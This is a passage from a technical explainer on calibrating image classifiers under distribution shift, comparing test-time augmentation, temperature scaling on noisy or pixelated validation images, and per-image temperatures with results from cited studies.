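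The radiology classifier was also better suited to transformed images because it started from a pretrained model and its fine-tuning included flips, quarter turns and noise. Its scans were resized to 224 by 224 by 160 points, so a small rotation destroyed less detail. DualTTA could also exclude bad copies, or all copies by setting $\omega$ to zero, whereas a plain average weights every copy equally.

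In *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023) fine-tuned nine convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet, including ResNets with batch normalisation. They averaged the logits for each original image and four mildly transformed copies, with rotations of at most 10 degrees, then applied a correction fitted on untransformed images. Mean accuracy on skin lesions rose from 85.1% to 86.9%. ECE on these familiar images rose from 2.7% to 3.3% with temperature scaling, but the Brier score improved.

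Unlike the two 2026 studies, this one included explicit shifts. Averaging improved calibration on every type of corruption in CIFAR-100, and improved Brier scores on skin images from hospitals in New York and Sydney. With temperature scaling alone, one network was at least 80% confident on 540 of the 830 New York images and got 75.2% of those right. Adding averaging kept the number of confident predictions at 540 and raised their accuracy to 78.7%. The gain is useful but small, and both accuracies are close to the 74% that calling every lesion harmless would achieve on the whole New York set.

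### Correcting confidence on transformed validation images

A confidence correction fitted on clean images can fail under shift, as the shelter's did when it raised confidence to suit upright photographs. One remedy is to fit it on transformed copies too. Suppose the developer tilts and blurs the ten upright photographs, and the classifier's results on the copies match those on the volunteers' pictures. A single temperature fitted to the originals and copies together is about 1.2 instead of 0.72. ECE on the tilted photographs falls from 0.21 to 0.11, while ECE on the upright ones rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

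In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020), Tomani, Gruber and colleagues tested this idea with noise instead of tilt. They added random noise to every pixel of the validation images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in equal steps to the level of guessing. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on rotated, shifted, sheared and shrunken images, and ImageNet networks on the usual corruptions. The table shows average ECE for some of the networks.

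| Test and network | No correction | Temperature from clean images | Temperature from noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 |

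The noisy images gave a better temperature for nine of the eleven networks. On uncorrupted ImageNet photographs, however, that temperature left calibration about as poor as it was without correction. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, largely avoided this problem. But it can change the predicted class, and it lowered accuracy substantially when there were few validation images.

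Roschewitz and colleagues object that such a correction can only work as well as the transformations capture the shift met in use. Tomani made a similar criticism in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023), that the method makes a strong assumption about the coming shift. Yet in the 2020 experiment, noise improved calibration on rotated and shifted images, which look nothing like noisy ones. A temperature is a single number that depends on how overconfident the network is, so the validation images may only need to produce about the right amount of overconfidence. This would also explain why unrelated textures helped in Roschewitz and colleagues' experiments.

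The strength of the transformation may therefore matter more than its kind. When Tomani and colleagues replaced the noise with four corruptions (speckle noise, blur, spatter and saturation), VGG19's average ECE on the CIFAR-10 tests was 0.102, better than with clean images but worse than with pixel noise. These tests included rotations of up to 90 degrees and images shrunk to a tenth of their size, so they favour any method that lowers confidence a lot. The same temperature could make a classifier underconfident under a mild shift.

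Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, try to choose the pixelation strength automatically. They make six versions of the validation set, one unchanged and five increasingly pixelated, and fit a temperature to each. They compare the classifier's average confidence on the new, unlabelled images with its average confidence on each version, and use the temperature from the closest match. About 100 new images are enough for the comparison.

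On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings, the method lowered ECE to 10.7%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary temperature scaling. Using all six versions together gave 15.9%, so nearly all the gain came from choosing the strength. On ImageNetV2, a milder shift, the method helped little, lowering ECE from 4.8% to 4.4% on the main version.

The method fails if confidence stays high while accuracy drops. The shelter's classifier was equally confident on upright and tilted photographs, so it would get the temperature for upright ones. Something similar may have happened on Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles. In 4 of the 12 shifts between styles, the method had the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling, as would happen if the method had selected the unchanged images. In one of these four shifts, ECE was 28%. Over all 12 shifts, the method's ECE averaged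 14.3%, slightly worse than the 13.9% for ordinary temperature scaling. These networks had also trained on unlabelled images in the new style, which may have kept their confidence high.

Tomani and colleagues' 2023 method gives each test image its own temperature, without using transformed images. The temperature rises with the distance between the image's features and those of the nearest training images. Adding this method to temperature scaling lowered DenseNet-169's average ECE from 6.6% to 4.8% on ImageNet images ranging from clean to heavily corrupted. Roschewitz and colleagues tested it on natural shifts and found that it helped considerably with mammograms from other scanners, made little difference on many datasets, and worsened calibration on tissue slides when combined with some other corrections.
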